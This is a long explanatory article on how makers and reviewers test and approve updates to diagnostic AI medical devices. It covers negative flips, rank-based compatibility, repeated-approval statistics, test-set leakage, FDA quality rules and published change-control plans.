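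The simplest protection is to choose one candidate on the tuning data and run only that one on the sequestered test set. Makers with too few labelled cases for a separate test set could use Sunaryono's proposed approval rule. It divides the labelled cases into three parts, chooses the best update on two and tests it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It accepts an update only if the lower confidence limit for the gain exceeds a set minimum. In the 12 clinical tasks, the share of accepted updates that brought no real improvement fell from 20% to zero. However, the tasks came from only six sources, and the reduction was not statistically clear when the analysis compared sources instead of tasks. The rule also requires a measurable gain, so it would reject an update that added support for a new scanner but left accuracy unchanged.

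### The 60 newly missed patients

Even a non-inferior candidate can make mistakes that the old model did not. The 60 patients whom the old model found and the candidate misses are called negative flips, and they amount to 18 newly missed patients a day across the pneumonia service. The candidate also finds 24 patients a day whom the old model would have missed.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who has learned to trust a system's predictions for elderly patients. An update raises overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors for elderly patients, and the doctor doesn't know to be more careful. The researchers tested the idea in a game where an AI helped online workers spot defective objects. Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced new kinds of error, the workers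 scored lower than they would have with the old AI. The game is only indirect evidence about radiologists, because they can judge an image for themselves, while nobody could become an expert at the game.

Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. For sick patients in the example, it is 1,740/1,800, or 96.7%. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate, which divides the number of negative flips by the number of all test cases:

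NFR = (cases the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong) / (all test cases)

Among the sick patients, this is 60/2,000, or 3%. A full test set also includes healthy patients, so a single rate for everyone would combine missed pneumonia with new false alarms. The reviewer should ask for separate rates for sick and healthy patients and check which denominator the maker used.

Some negative flips happen even without new training data. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. A maker could measure this background rate by retraining the old model on its old data. If this retraining alone produced about 50 new misses among the 2,000 sick patients, the new data might not be responsible for most of the 60.

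The number of flips doesn't measure how serious they are. A radiologist spending two minutes on each image could review all 60 in two hours, and might find that most show faint, easily missed disease, or that many show severe pneumonia. If 40 of the images came from one make of scanner, the model's maker would have a specific fault to investigate.

It is debatable whether a newly missed patient should count for more than a newly found one. The harm to a patient is the same whether or not an earlier version would have caught the disease. But clinicians may have learned to rely on the software for these cases, which makes a new miss more likely to go unnoticed. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that lets users assign different weights to the two kinds of change. With 80 newly found patients and 60 newly missed ones, the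 retrained model does more harm than good if a new miss counts for more than about 1.33 new finds. Anyone who uses such a weight should choose it before seeing the results.

Makers can also train a model to make fewer negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes the main methods as ensembles, which combine several models, and distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one. Yan and colleagues used distillation with extra weight on cases the old model got right. On a standard image collection, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the new model's error rate stayed at about 30%. A low negative flip rate isn't enough by itself, because an exact copy of the old model would have no negative flips but would correct none of the old model's errors.

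### When the order of patients changes

Some diagnostic software ranks patients instead of flagging them, for example to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first. Negative flips depend on a threshold, so they may miss changes in the order. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) introduced a measure for ranking models, called rank-based compatibility. A model orders a pair of one sick and one healthy patient correctly if it gives the sick patient the higher score. Rank-based compatibility is the share of pairs ordered correctly by the old model that the new model also orders correctly.

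In their illustration, 11 patients form 30 such pairs. The old model orders 26 correctly and the new one 28, so AUROC rises. The new model correctly orders 25 of the 26 pairs that the old model got right, which gives a rank-based compatibility of 25/26, or about 96%.

A retrained model can have a higher AUROC than the old one and still reverse many pairs that the old model orders correctly. If A is the old model's AUROC and B is the new model's, and B is at least as high as A, compatibility can be as low as (A + B − 1)/A. On the earlier test set of 1,000 radiographs, an update that raises AUROC from 0.85 to 0.87 could reverse up to 11,700 of the 76,500 correctly ordered pairs, reducing compatibility to 85%.

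Ötles and colleagues trained models to predict deaths in intensive care and added a penalty for reversing pairs of patients that the original model had ranked correctly. Average compatibility rose from 0.947 to 0.966. They report no significant loss of AUROC, but the interval for the change ran from −0.030 to 0.011, so a meaningful loss is still possible. They didn't test how clinicians respond to reversals. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows what counts as a good compatibility value, so for now the measure is more useful for comparing two candidate models than as a pass mark.

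### An update that added laboratory results

An update may also add a kind of data that only some patients have. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, using records of 78,475 emergency department visits to a US academic hospital. The model used information such as age and vital signs to predict, three hours after each patient arrived, whether the hospital would admit them. The researchers compared two ways of updating it on the same newer data. Ordinary retraining kept the old inputs, while the other update added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had within three hours of arriving.

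Adding laboratory results worked better than ordinary retraining by the usual measures, with an AUROC of 0.802 compared with 0.767. The researchers then put the 20% of patients with the highest scores on an alert list and counted how many of the patients who were later admitted were on it. They wrote down their hypotheses before training any model at a second hospital, then repeated the test on 100,000 stays there.

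| Hospital and update | Admitted patients without laboratory results on the list | All admitted patients on the list |
|---|---|---|
| First, ordinary retraining | 18.8% | 35.9% |
| First, laboratory results added | 4.2% | 38.4% |
| First, added with two thresholds | 18.7% | 38.1% |
| Second, ordinary retraining | 22.6% | 37.8% |
| Second, laboratory results added | 4.9% | 40.6% |
| Second, added with two thresholds | 22.4% | 40.1% |

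At the first hospital, the update flagged about 38 of 889 admitted patients without laboratory results in each test set, compared with 167 after ordinary retraining. For each such patient it dropped, it flagged about three more admitted patients who had results. It also flagged fewer patients without results at every list size from 5% to 50%, and in every group the researchers checked by race, age, sex and insurance.

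The main cause was that doctors order tests for patients who look ill. Laboratory results were available for 91.5% of admitted patients and 76.8% of the others, so the model learned that an untested patient was less likely to be admitted. This was true on average, and the updated model predicted that 26.7% of untested patients would be admitted, which was closer to the actual 22.7% than the ordinarily retrained model's 33.9%. But the update was no better at identifying which untested patients were sick, and it moved nearly all of them down the list together.

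To separate the causes, the researchers gave one version of the model only an indicator of whether a patient had test results. It put 9.6% of admitted untested patients on the list, about half the rate after ordinary retraining. A version with the results but no indicator put 11.6% on the list, so leaving out the indicator would not have solved the problem.

Adding laboratory results also changed how the model used its old inputs. The weight given to age, for example, fell by about a quarter, probably because the laboratory results carried some of the same information. Untested patients lost the benefit of the old weighting and had no laboratory results to make up for it. The update reversed 5.7% of the pairs of untested patients that the original model had ordered correctly, compared with 4.0% after ordinary retraining. Models built from decision trees showed little of this extra reordering,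 but they dropped just as many untested patients from the list.

Measuring rank-based compatibility among untested patients would not have revealed the main problem. One version kept the original model fixed and only added points for laboratory results, so the order of untested patients couldn't change. Yet its list included just 7.3% of the untested patients who were admitted, because tested patients had moved above untested ones in the ranking.

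The most effective remedy left the model unchanged and set separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results. The thresholds were chosen so that untested patients received the same share of alerts as after ordinary retraining. This restored almost all the lost alerts and kept most of the overall gain. At the first hospital, however, only 11.7% of untested Black patients who were admitted were on the list, compared with 14.2% under ordinary retraining. The method also preserves any unfairness in the earlier shares, so clinicians need to decide what the shares should be.

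These updates were simulated on past records and show missed alerts, not harm to patients. Admission is also partly a doctor's decision, and doctors may order tests because they already plan to admit someone. However, the researchers had already found a smaller loss in an experiment that used a clearer clinical outcome (admission to intensive care or death) and a list of the top 5% of patients. Among untested patients who had that outcome, the share on the list fell from 30.7% to 22.7%, and separate thresholds raised it to 27.8%. Adding the text of chest X-ray reports to a similar model made almost no difference to accuracy or ranking.

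An update can create a subgroup that no standard list includes. If the maker of the pneumonia service added blood test results to its model's inputs, it would need to measure the candidate's performance separately for patients without a blood test, even if the candidate passed for every age group, sex and hospital.

### Predictions that change with each retraining

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) studied how stable predictions are for individual patients. They used four glucose-monitor datasets from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict which weeks would bring repeated episodes of severe high blood sugar. They divided each dataset into six periods and compared four policies: never retraining, retraining on all past data, retraining on a random sample of it, and retraining on the latest period only.

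Using all past data or a random sample gave the best AUROCs, about 0.65, compared with about 0.60 for the other two policies. Arbitrariness, which is how often models trained on different random samples of the same data disagree about a patient, was lowest with all past data. Using only the latest period gave a wider gap in sensitivity than using all past data when patients were grouped by age, parents' education or income, but a narrower gap between boys and girls. These figures only partly support the researchers' conclusion that using only the latest period consistently widened the gaps between groups.

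From 0% to 7% of predictions changed between one retraining and the next. This range includes corrections as well as new errors, so it isn't a negative flip rate. Predictions were unstable for more patients from lower-income households (5.4%) than from higher-income ones (3.6%), and for more older children (4.2%) than younger ones (1.3%). AUROC did not always reveal these differences.

The models were weak and the groups small, so the exact figures may not apply to a commercial diagnostic device. The method could still help a reviewer. If the maker trains the candidate several times on random samples of the same data, it can identify patients whose result depends on the sample used. If these include many of the 60 newly missed patients, the maker could try averaging several models before seeking approval for the update.

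## Approving one update after another

A maker that retrains the pneumonia model twice a year will compare an old model with a new one twenty times in ten years. A test that works well for one update can fail over such a series, because the small losses it permits can add up. The chance of approving at least one bad candidate by luck also grows with every test.

Suppose sensitivity starts at 90%, and the maker compares each candidate only with the version in use, allowing a non-inferiority margin of 2 points. If every update lowers sensitivity by 1 point, every candidate is within the margin. After ten approvals, sensitivity is 80% and the service misses 120 sick patients a day instead of 60, even though every approval followed the plan. A larger test set makes these approvals more likely. If the candidate and the version in use disagree on 7% of sick patients, a candidate with a true loss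 of 1 point passes about 39% of the time with 2,000 sick patients in the test set and about 92% of the time with 8,000, because the larger test can show more clearly that the loss is under 2 points.

Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where each new drug may only have to be non-inferior to the one before it.

Repeated testing also raises the chance that an unacceptable update passes by luck. A candidate whose true loss equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing a test that uses the lower end of a 95% interval. If the maker tests 20 such candidates, each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Testing 20 candidates takes ten years at two updates a year, but only about three weeks with nightly retraining.

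### Six approval policies

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a maker that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic model. They counted an update as acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 points and at least one of them rose. They compared six policies:

- Fixed keeps the first model for good.
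- Blind approves every update.
- Reset tests each candidate against the latest approved version.
- Baseline tests each candidate against the original version.
- BAC (bad approval count) tests each candidate against every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) does the same, but permits more risk after a proven improvement.

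Blind, Reset and Baseline do not control errors across a series of updates. Reset and Baseline test every candidate at the same 5% level, however many came before it.

BAC counts an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. In the simulations, it kept the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive periods to 0.2 or less. Each candidate's tests use up part of this 0.2, which becomes available again once those tests fall outside the 15 periods. With one candidate per period and equal shares of the 0.2, a bad candidate would have at most about a 1.3% chance of approval. BAC compares each candidate with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. A bad candidate can therefore be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, so BAC can use the candidate's full share in every comparison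 without raising the overall risk.

BABR also checks whether a version is better than the last proven improvement, and each version that passes adds to the budget. A maker can't inflate the budget by alternating between two equivalent versions, because neither is better than the other.

The table gives results from three of the simulations. The last column is an average over the whole run, while the others show the final model.

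| Policy | Final sensitivity, candidates slowly declining | Final sensitivity, candidates improving then fluctuating | Average sensitivity, retraining on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, each candidate lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated with each update. Any one of these updates is acceptable on its own, but two in a row lower both measures by 1.25 points. Reset kept approving them because it compared each candidate only with the previous version.

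Baseline failed in the second simulation because the original model was weak. Once the service had improved by about 10 points, a candidate much worse than the current version could still beat the original. Reset did slightly better there than the policies with error control, so that simulation alone would not have shown Reset's weakness.

In the third simulation, every policy except Fixed ended with a sensitivity of about 95%. BAC and BABR took longer to get there because they were more cautious, and patients would have had a weaker model in the meantime.

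These results depend on stable conditions. When the researchers made the ranking of models change over time, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating, although the average gap over the whole run was about 2.5 points. They recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably constant before using either controlled policy. They found that no policy they studied could control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. As a compromise, they suggest that human experts carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years while an automatic policy handles the updates in between.

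### When patients and practice keep changing

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposed a method for changing conditions that runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving every update immediately to never using the model. After each period, the method scores every strategy on newly labelled cases and multiplies its weight by exp(−λ × loss), where λ controls how fast the weights change. With λ at 1.6, the average in the simulations, a strategy with a loss of 0.1 gains 38% in weight each period relative to one with a loss of 0.3. The service then uses a weighted mix of model versions and gives no result for some patients.

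The option of giving no result makes a guarantee possible. If a missing result has a known cost, the method can keep the average loss below that cost plus a margin, however bad the candidates are. The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- Conditions change by no more than a known amount between recent periods and the next one. The model itself may cause some of the change.
- Every period supplies a random sample of current patients with correct diagnoses.
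- The maker can put a missing result and a wrong result on the same scale of cost.

In four simulated settings, a version of the method that chose among 12 strategies did at least as well as the best of four fixed strategies. Feng also tested it on intensive care records from 2009 to 2019, using a model that predicted deaths in hospital and was due for retraining every quarter. Blind approval had the lowest average loss, at 0.075, and the new method came close, at about 0.08. This is weak support for blind approval, because performance drifted slowly in these records. The dataset's curators had shifted dates by up to a year to protect privacy, which would have hidden some of the drift.

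The method would not work well with human review before each update. The mix of versions changes every period, so a reviewer would have no single candidate to approve and could only approve the strategies and limits in advance. The guarantee also applies only to average loss, so performance could be poor for a whole period without violating the guarantee.

### How a test set leaks

The 40% figure assumed new test cases for every candidate. Makers are tempted to reuse a test set because good labels are expensive. Even if nobody trains on the test set, developers learn something about it from every result. If they change how the model treats faint shadows, they will probably extend the change if the candidate passes and reverse it if the candidate fails. After many rounds, the model fits the peculiarities of those test images, and its score overstates how well it will do on new patients.

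*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), which has several FDA co-authors, simulated a developer who learned only whether each update had passed. The developer tested 50 updates on the same 100 cases. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer adjusted the weights of irrelevant inputs and, whenever a change passed, went further in the same direction. In 75% of runs, at least one inferior update passed. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

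Leakage explains only part of the 75%, because the study used a 10% error level, and 50 tests at that level would often pass a bad candidate by chance, even on new cases. The simulated developer was also trying to exploit the answers, which most real developers would not do deliberately.

### Fresh cases and other remedies

Using new test cases for every update is the most dependable remedy, and it also keeps the test representative of current patients. However, labeling takes radiologists 100 hours per 1,000 images. If new cases are scarce, the maker should at least use separate data for choosing an update and for testing it, as Sunaryono's rule does.

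A plan can also limit how many times the maker may use a test set. The limit should count failures as well as approvals, since both give the maker information about the test set. Zhang and colleagues treat a repaired candidate as a new attempt, which needs new data unless the maker set out a valid series of tests in advance.

Coarse feedback tells developers less about each result, for example only whether a candidate passed. This slows the leak of information about the test data but doesn't stop it, because developers can still choose the next candidate based on earlier results. If each test has two possible results, there are two possible second candidates and four possible third candidates, so three tests involve 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible candidates, and fifteen tests involve 32,767. The simplest correction divides the permitted error equally among all possible candidates, which makes each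 test extremely strict.

In the test-reuse study, Feng and colleagues found less wasteful corrections. When a candidate passes, its share of the permitted error goes to later tests. The calculation can also account for similar mistakes in successive versions and for a retraining plan the maker wrote beforehand. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 tests, an average of 5.5 updates passed under the best of these methods, compared with 2 under the simplest correction, and the final AUC was 0.80 instead of 0.75.

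Coarse feedback conflicts with a reviewer's need for a detailed comparison. Someone has to examine the images from the 60 newly missed patients, but if the developers see them, the test set is no longer sequestered. The maker can have people outside the development team examine the cases and give the developers only a decision. If the developers need the images to fix a fault, the maker should remove those cases from the test set.

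Adding random noise to reported scores also hides detail. The method has mathematical guarantees, but Feng and colleagues point out that these require either very large amounts of noise or test sets too big for many fields. If a maker's test set includes 2,000 sick patients, noise large enough to protect the test could also hide a real loss of 1 or 2 points.

Finally, the maker can retire a test set after a certain number of uses and move its cases into the training data. It should set that number beforehand, because otherwise it could retire a set after an unwelcome result to get an easier test. The FDA lets the maker choose among these remedies.

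### An error budget for the life of the device

Testing each update on fresh cases prevents leakage, but in a long enough series a bad update will still pass by luck. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) therefore gives each update a smaller error allowance than the last. If δ is the total risk allowed over the life of the system, update number r gets 6δ/(π²r²). These allowances never total more than δ, however many updates there are.

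The table shows approximately how many sick patients the pneumonia service needs for an 80% chance of passing an update that is as sensitive as the old model. The numbers come from the formula, with a total risk of 5%, a 2-point margin and disagreement on 7% of sick patients.

| Update | Error allowance | Sick patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 1,300 |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 1,900 |
| 10th | 0.030% | 3,200 |
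| 20th | 0.0076% | 3,800 |

The allowance shrinks 400-fold over 20 updates, while the test set only has to triple. However, the 3,800 sick patients in that test set must be new. If 10% of images show pneumonia, radiologists must label about 38,000 images to find them, which takes 3,800 hours.

Sun and colleagues avoided this cost because they tested AI agents that analyse drug studies and product experiments, for which a computer can generate unlimited new data with known answers. Over ten rounds of updates with a target error rate of 5%, error rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% in the two examples without their checks, and at most 4.5% with them. A maker of diagnostic AI can use the same budget but has to collect new data from real patients.

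Balachandran's method would reduce labelling work by requiring labels only for cases on which two models disagree. It too can spread one error budget over an unlimited series of updates, and it draws its cases from live use, so each update gets new ones. But the experiments were not on medical devices, and the main guarantees assume that the mix of cases stays constant during a test.

An error budget limits false approvals, but it doesn't prevent the slide from 90% to 80%, because every approval in that slide was correct under the rule. To prevent the slide, the maker has to change what it compares the candidate with.

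### Choosing the reference version

Comparing each candidate with both the original and the last modified version, as the FDA recommends, would stop the gradual decline in performance early. After two losses of 1 point each, a candidate is 2 points below the original and has only a 2.5% chance of passing. The comparison with the latest version also prevents a single update from undoing a large earlier improvement, which Baseline would allow.

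A slower loss can still pass both comparisons. Suppose good updates raise sensitivity from 90% to 95%, and then six updates lose 1 point each. Sensitivity ends at 89%, within 2 points of the original, and no update was more than 1 point below its predecessor. The service now misses 66 sick patients a day, compared with 30 at its best. Testing against every approved version, as BAC does, would catch this. The FDA's suggested questions for makers come close to that approach, since they cover performance relative to "previously validated versions, including the original version".

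Both comparisons can also miss a decline that affects all versions. If new scanners cut the original model's sensitivity to 80% and the latest version's to 81%, a candidate at 80% is within 2 points of each, but it misses twice as many sick patients as the original did when the FDA authorised it. A fixed minimum, such as 88%, would block the candidate. But it would also block one that reached 85%, leaving the hospitals with the version at 81%. The maker would have to look for a better candidate or ask the FDA to authorise a different plan.

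Testing only on the original cases would miss the problem, because none of them came from the new scanners. The maker therefore needs to run the original model on current cases, which means keeping a working copy of it for the life of the device. The original model may be unable to process types of images that later updates added support for, and the comparison would have to leave those images out.

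A change in the reference standard can make an old result misleading as a baseline. Suppose radiologists reading X-rays identified 100 patients with pneumonia, and the original model flagged 90 of them. CT scans of the same study group later reveal 25 more cases, of which the model had flagged 5. The model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 76% (95/125). An updated model with 80% sensitivity against the CT diagnoses is better than the original, but would look worse if compared with the old 90%.

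The FDA asks makers whether the reference standard for an update differs from the one that supported the original authorisation. If it does, the maker should score every version against the same labels. If those labels are CT diagnoses, they still favour a candidate trained on CT diagnoses over an original model trained on X-ray readings. The candidate may therefore score higher overall but do worse on the cases that the original was built to find. If the maker has kept the older labels, it can also score both models against those to check whether the candidate still finds these cases.

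## The sign-off: who approves the update and what they are shown

A candidate that has passed every test still needs someone to approve it. In the United States, quality-system rules require this approval, so it applies to both small and large updates, with or without a PCCP. In its 2026 clearance letter for BAC, software that reads mammograms, the FDA reminded the maker, DeepHealth, that manufacturers must review, approve and document design changes "regardless of whether a change requires premarket review".

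### What a maker must do before release

The US rules now incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard that many device makers already followed in Europe, so one approval procedure can serve both markets. *Quality Management System Regulation* (eCFR, 2024) applies the standard's design requirements to all class II and III devices and to class I devices automated with software. If a maker breaks these requirements, its device is legally adulterated.

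Tartal, in *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, an FDA training presentation, lists what a maker has to do before it puts a design change into use:

- Review. An "appropriate team" examines the change, proposes any necessary action and records the results.
- Verification. The maker checks that the product meets its specification. For the pneumonia service, this includes checking that the servers load the right weights, apply the right threshold and reproduce the scores from the test.
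- Validation, where appropriate. The maker checks that the product suits its intended use. The test has to use representative product, so testing the model by itself may not be enough if the live service crops or resizes each image first.
- Approval. Someone accepts the change, and the maker keeps the records in the device's design file.

The review must also consider the effect on products already delivered, according to Greenlight Guru's *Definitive Guide to Change Management & Change Control for Medical Devices*. Updating a cloud service replaces the old model everywhere, but the old results stay in patients' records. If a patient scored 0.4 in January and 0.6 in March, and the maker updated the model in February, the clinician needs to know that the update may have caused the rise.

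ISO 13485 requires the review team to include people from the functions concerned and other specialists, and the record to name them and give the date. It doesn't set how long they must spend or how much evidence they must see. The previous US rule, in the edition printed by the GPO (2014), also required each design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485's design review clause doesn't require this, but another clause makes top management ensure that people who verify work affecting quality have the independence and authority they need, so a maker should still be able to show that its reviewers were free to refuse.

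Two other standards add detail, and DeepHealth followed both for BAC. Under IEC 62304, which covers medical software, the maker approves each change request, retests the changed software, assesses the remaining known defects, and records exactly which version it released and how it built it. Med Device Online's *Navigating The New Era Of Design Controls For SaMDs* explains that the standard specifies which records must exist but not how the maker produces them, and that its second edition accepts automated tests as evidence. A passed automated test can therefore support an approval, but it doesn't replace the one ISO 13485 requires.

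ISO 14971 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the standard, the maker decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, reduces any risk above that level, and checks that the fixes haven't created new risks. In the earlier example, a statistician can count the 60 newly missed patients, but a clinician has to judge how severe the harm is. The severity is low if radiologists would find the disease anyway and high if the software's failure to flag it delays treatment.

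According to Med Device Online, FDA inspectors can now read a device maker's internal audits, which the old rule exempted from routine inspection. If an audit found that managers were approving updates within minutes of receiving the file, an inspector could ask what the company did about it.

### Five roles in the review

None of the three standards gives a list of job titles. The maker of the pneumonia service could divide the work like this:

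| Role | What this person has to establish |
|---|---|
| Developer | What changed in the data, code and model, and how many candidates the team tried |
| Clinical reviewer | Whether the reference diagnoses are sound and how much harm the new errors could do |
| Statistician | Whether the test followed the plan and how large a loss the results still allow |
| Regulatory lead | Whether the change is within the PCCP, and who else must approve it in each country |
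| Independent approver | Whether the evidence justifies release |

The developer shouldn't be the approver, because people who have spent six months on a model want it to be good. But the developer has to be available for questions, because they know which weaknesses the file leaves out. The approver also shouldn't report to the manager who promised customers a release date, or receive a bonus that depends on meeting it. In a small company, one person might serve as both statistician and regulatory lead, and an outside clinician could be the approver. An outsider paid by the maker isn't fully independent, but they didn't build the model they are reviewing.

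If the clinical reviewer objects and the approver releases the update anyway, the record should include the objection and the reason for overruling it. Otherwise, someone who later investigates a missed diagnosis will see the signatures but won't know that the reviewer objected.

### What belongs in the review file

The law requires records but leaves their layout to the maker. Much of a useful file can come from the questions that the FDA suggests for a PCCP:

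| Part of the file | Contents for the pneumonia update |
|---|---|
| Data changes | New and removed cases by hospital, month and scanner; who or what supplied each diagnosis |
| Results against fixed criteria | Each criterion beside its result, with the date the maker set it; every failed attempt; earlier uses of the test set |
| Subgroup results | Number of sick patients, change in sensitivity and confidence interval for each group |
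| Newly wrong cases | All 60 newly missed patients and a sample of the new false alarms |
| Known defects | Each unresolved fault, the patients it could affect and the reason for accepting it |
| Exact release | Version number, checksum of the model, threshold, image processing and draft notice to hospitals |
| Rollback plan | The version to return to, what would trigger the return and who can order it |

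A new version also needs a new unique device identifier, the code that distinguishes one device version from another, according to a summary of the August 2025 guidance by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). A hospital that records the right identifier can later work out which version produced a disputed result.

The file should also put failed and borderline results first, next to the criteria. If the loss of 6 points on portable X-ray machines appears on page 312, after pages of passing results, the maker has disclosed it, but a busy approver may never reach it.

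### Reading images and reading summary results

Reviewers can better judge how often a candidate fails from summary results, and why it fails from individual images. Suppose a clinician reads 50 random radiographs from a test set in which 10% of patients have pneumonia and the candidate newly misses 3% of those patients. There is about a 14% chance that the 50 include even one newly missed patient. A reviewer who looked only at these images would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

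Summary results can't show that most of the newly missed pneumonias lie behind the heart unless someone has counted the misses by location. A clinician may notice the pattern after reading a few of those images. The clinician's time is therefore best spent on cases where the current and updated models disagree.

New false alarms, unlike the 60 newly missed patients, are usually too numerous to read in full. If the test set also includes 18,000 healthy patients and the candidate newly flags 4% of them, reading all 720 images at two minutes each would take 24 hours. A random sample of 60 would take two hours. If one fault caused 5% of the new false alarms, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one example, but it would include only three on average, which may be too few for anyone to notice the pattern. Sampling separately from each hospital and scanner type would make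 a local fault easier to see.

The clinician should also read the images of the 80 newly found patients, mixed in with those of the 60 newly missed ones, without knowing which model flagged which image. Reading only the misses can favour the candidate. If the clinician decided that 15 of the 60 never had pneumonia, removing them from the count of sick patients would raise the candidate's gain in sensitivity from 1 point to about 1.8. If the clinician also removed 20 of the 80 newly found patients, the gain would be only about 0.8 points. The official result should still use the reference diagnoses that the maker fixed before the test. Re-reading can give the approver a reason to hesitate, but the approver shouldn't use it to pass a candidate that failed the test.

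### Four possible decisions

The approver can release the candidate, release it with limits, return it for more evidence or reject it. Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the approver may release a candidate only if it met every criterion, and may reject it even then.

If the pneumonia plan required only non-inferiority overall, the approver would have to decide what to do about the portable machines. If the approver releases the candidate for all other machines, the maker's software should enforce the limit by checking which machine produced each image. An instruction in the manual to disregard results from portable machines would depend on radiologists at all sixty hospitals remembering it.

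Returning the file makes sense if evidence is missing, for example if the test set included only 100 sick patients with portable X-rays. The approver should first write down how many more cases the maker must collect and what result would be good enough. Otherwise, the maker could keep repeating the test until it gets a pass. The plan's limits on retesting a failed candidate still apply.

### What makers publish about their plans

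Hospitals see much less than the maker's reviewers do. If a device has a PCCP, the FDA's database may show little more than that the plan exists. For example, the 2025 entry for Anumana's software, which checks electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heartbeat, is marked "Yes" for an authorised PCCP. A hospital has to look at the public summary for the plan's contents.

DeepHealth's summary for BAC, one of the more informative, describes software that detects calcium deposits in the arteries of the breast. The plan allows two kinds of change. DeepHealth may add named mammography systems from GE, Siemens and Fujifilm, and it may update the models to improve overall performance, represent particular groups of patients better or correct drift. Each update has to meet the same acceptance criteria as the original device, with a paired comparison "when applicable". DeepHealth will train, tune and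 lock each new version before release, but the summary doesn't state whether people or software will put the updates into use. Users will learn about changes from the instructions for use.

The summary gives the original device's sensitivity, 96.0% on 2D mammograms and 90.5% on 3D ones, but not the minimum it had to reach. A hospital therefore can't tell by how much the device passed, or how much worse an update could be and still pass.

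The test data also lacked race for 87% of the 2D cases and 81% of the 3D cases. Only 14 women in the 2D set were recorded as Black and had calcifications. If the software had found 13 of them, its sensitivity for this group would have been 93%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 69% to 99%. Unless DeepHealth collects more complete records, its reviewers will struggle to tell whether an update meant to help a particular racial group has done so.

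Therapixel's MammoScreen, which looks for signs of breast cancer, has a narrower plan, authorised with version 4, that covers only additional imaging systems. For version 5, Therapixel wanted the software to accept extra views and new combinations of current and earlier mammograms, so it filed a new submission, even though the algorithm had not changed. The FDA cleared version 5 in June 2026 without a new PCCP.

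The public summary for version 5 also shows how a badly worded criterion can make a result impossible to judge. The stated aim was non-inferiority, but the criterion as printed requires the whole confidence interval for the difference to be above zero. For one combination of images, the interval for the difference in AUROC ran from −0.011 to 0.002. Therapixel probably meant that the lower limit had to be above a negative margin. The summary also prints identical results for two different combinations, which looks like a copying error. Neither problem shows that the software works badly, but an approver given a file like this should return it because the criterion and the result don't match.

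The law requires disclosure for one type of device. In February 2023 the FDA authorised Caption Health's software for estimating ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets out the FDA's rules for devices of this type. The labelling must state that the device has a PCCP, describe the changes made under it, include a version history and explain how users will hear about changes. The maker must also test enough cases from each important group of patients to give a confidence interval for that group. These rules apply to later makers of the same type of device, but not to makers of other types, such as pneumonia detectors.

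Some plans cover software that doesn't diagnose anything. GE HealthCare (2026) announced on June 4 that the FDA had cleared MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0 with a PCCP. The software outlines parts of the body on CT and MR scans for planning radiotherapy. The plan provides for future model updates to cover more of the anatomy, according to AuntMinnie's *GEHC nets FDA clearance for MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0*. A reviewer would have to judge such an update differently, by comparing its outlines with those drawn by experts. Clinicians can also see and correct a bad outline before treatment, but when diagnostic software misses a pneumonia, there is no mark on the screen for them to correct.

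### Changes that never reach the gate

Reviewers can stop only the changes submitted to them. If the manufacturer requires review only for retrained models, other changes can alter patients' results without being reviewed.

A new decision threshold is the simplest example. The FDA's 2025 clearance of Annalise Enterprise, which moves urgent chest X-rays up the queue and has no PCCP, includes results for pneumothorax at five thresholds:

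| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 97.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.250 | 96.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.300 | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| 0.350 | 93.1% | 95.6% |
| 0.400 | 90.7% | 96.7% |

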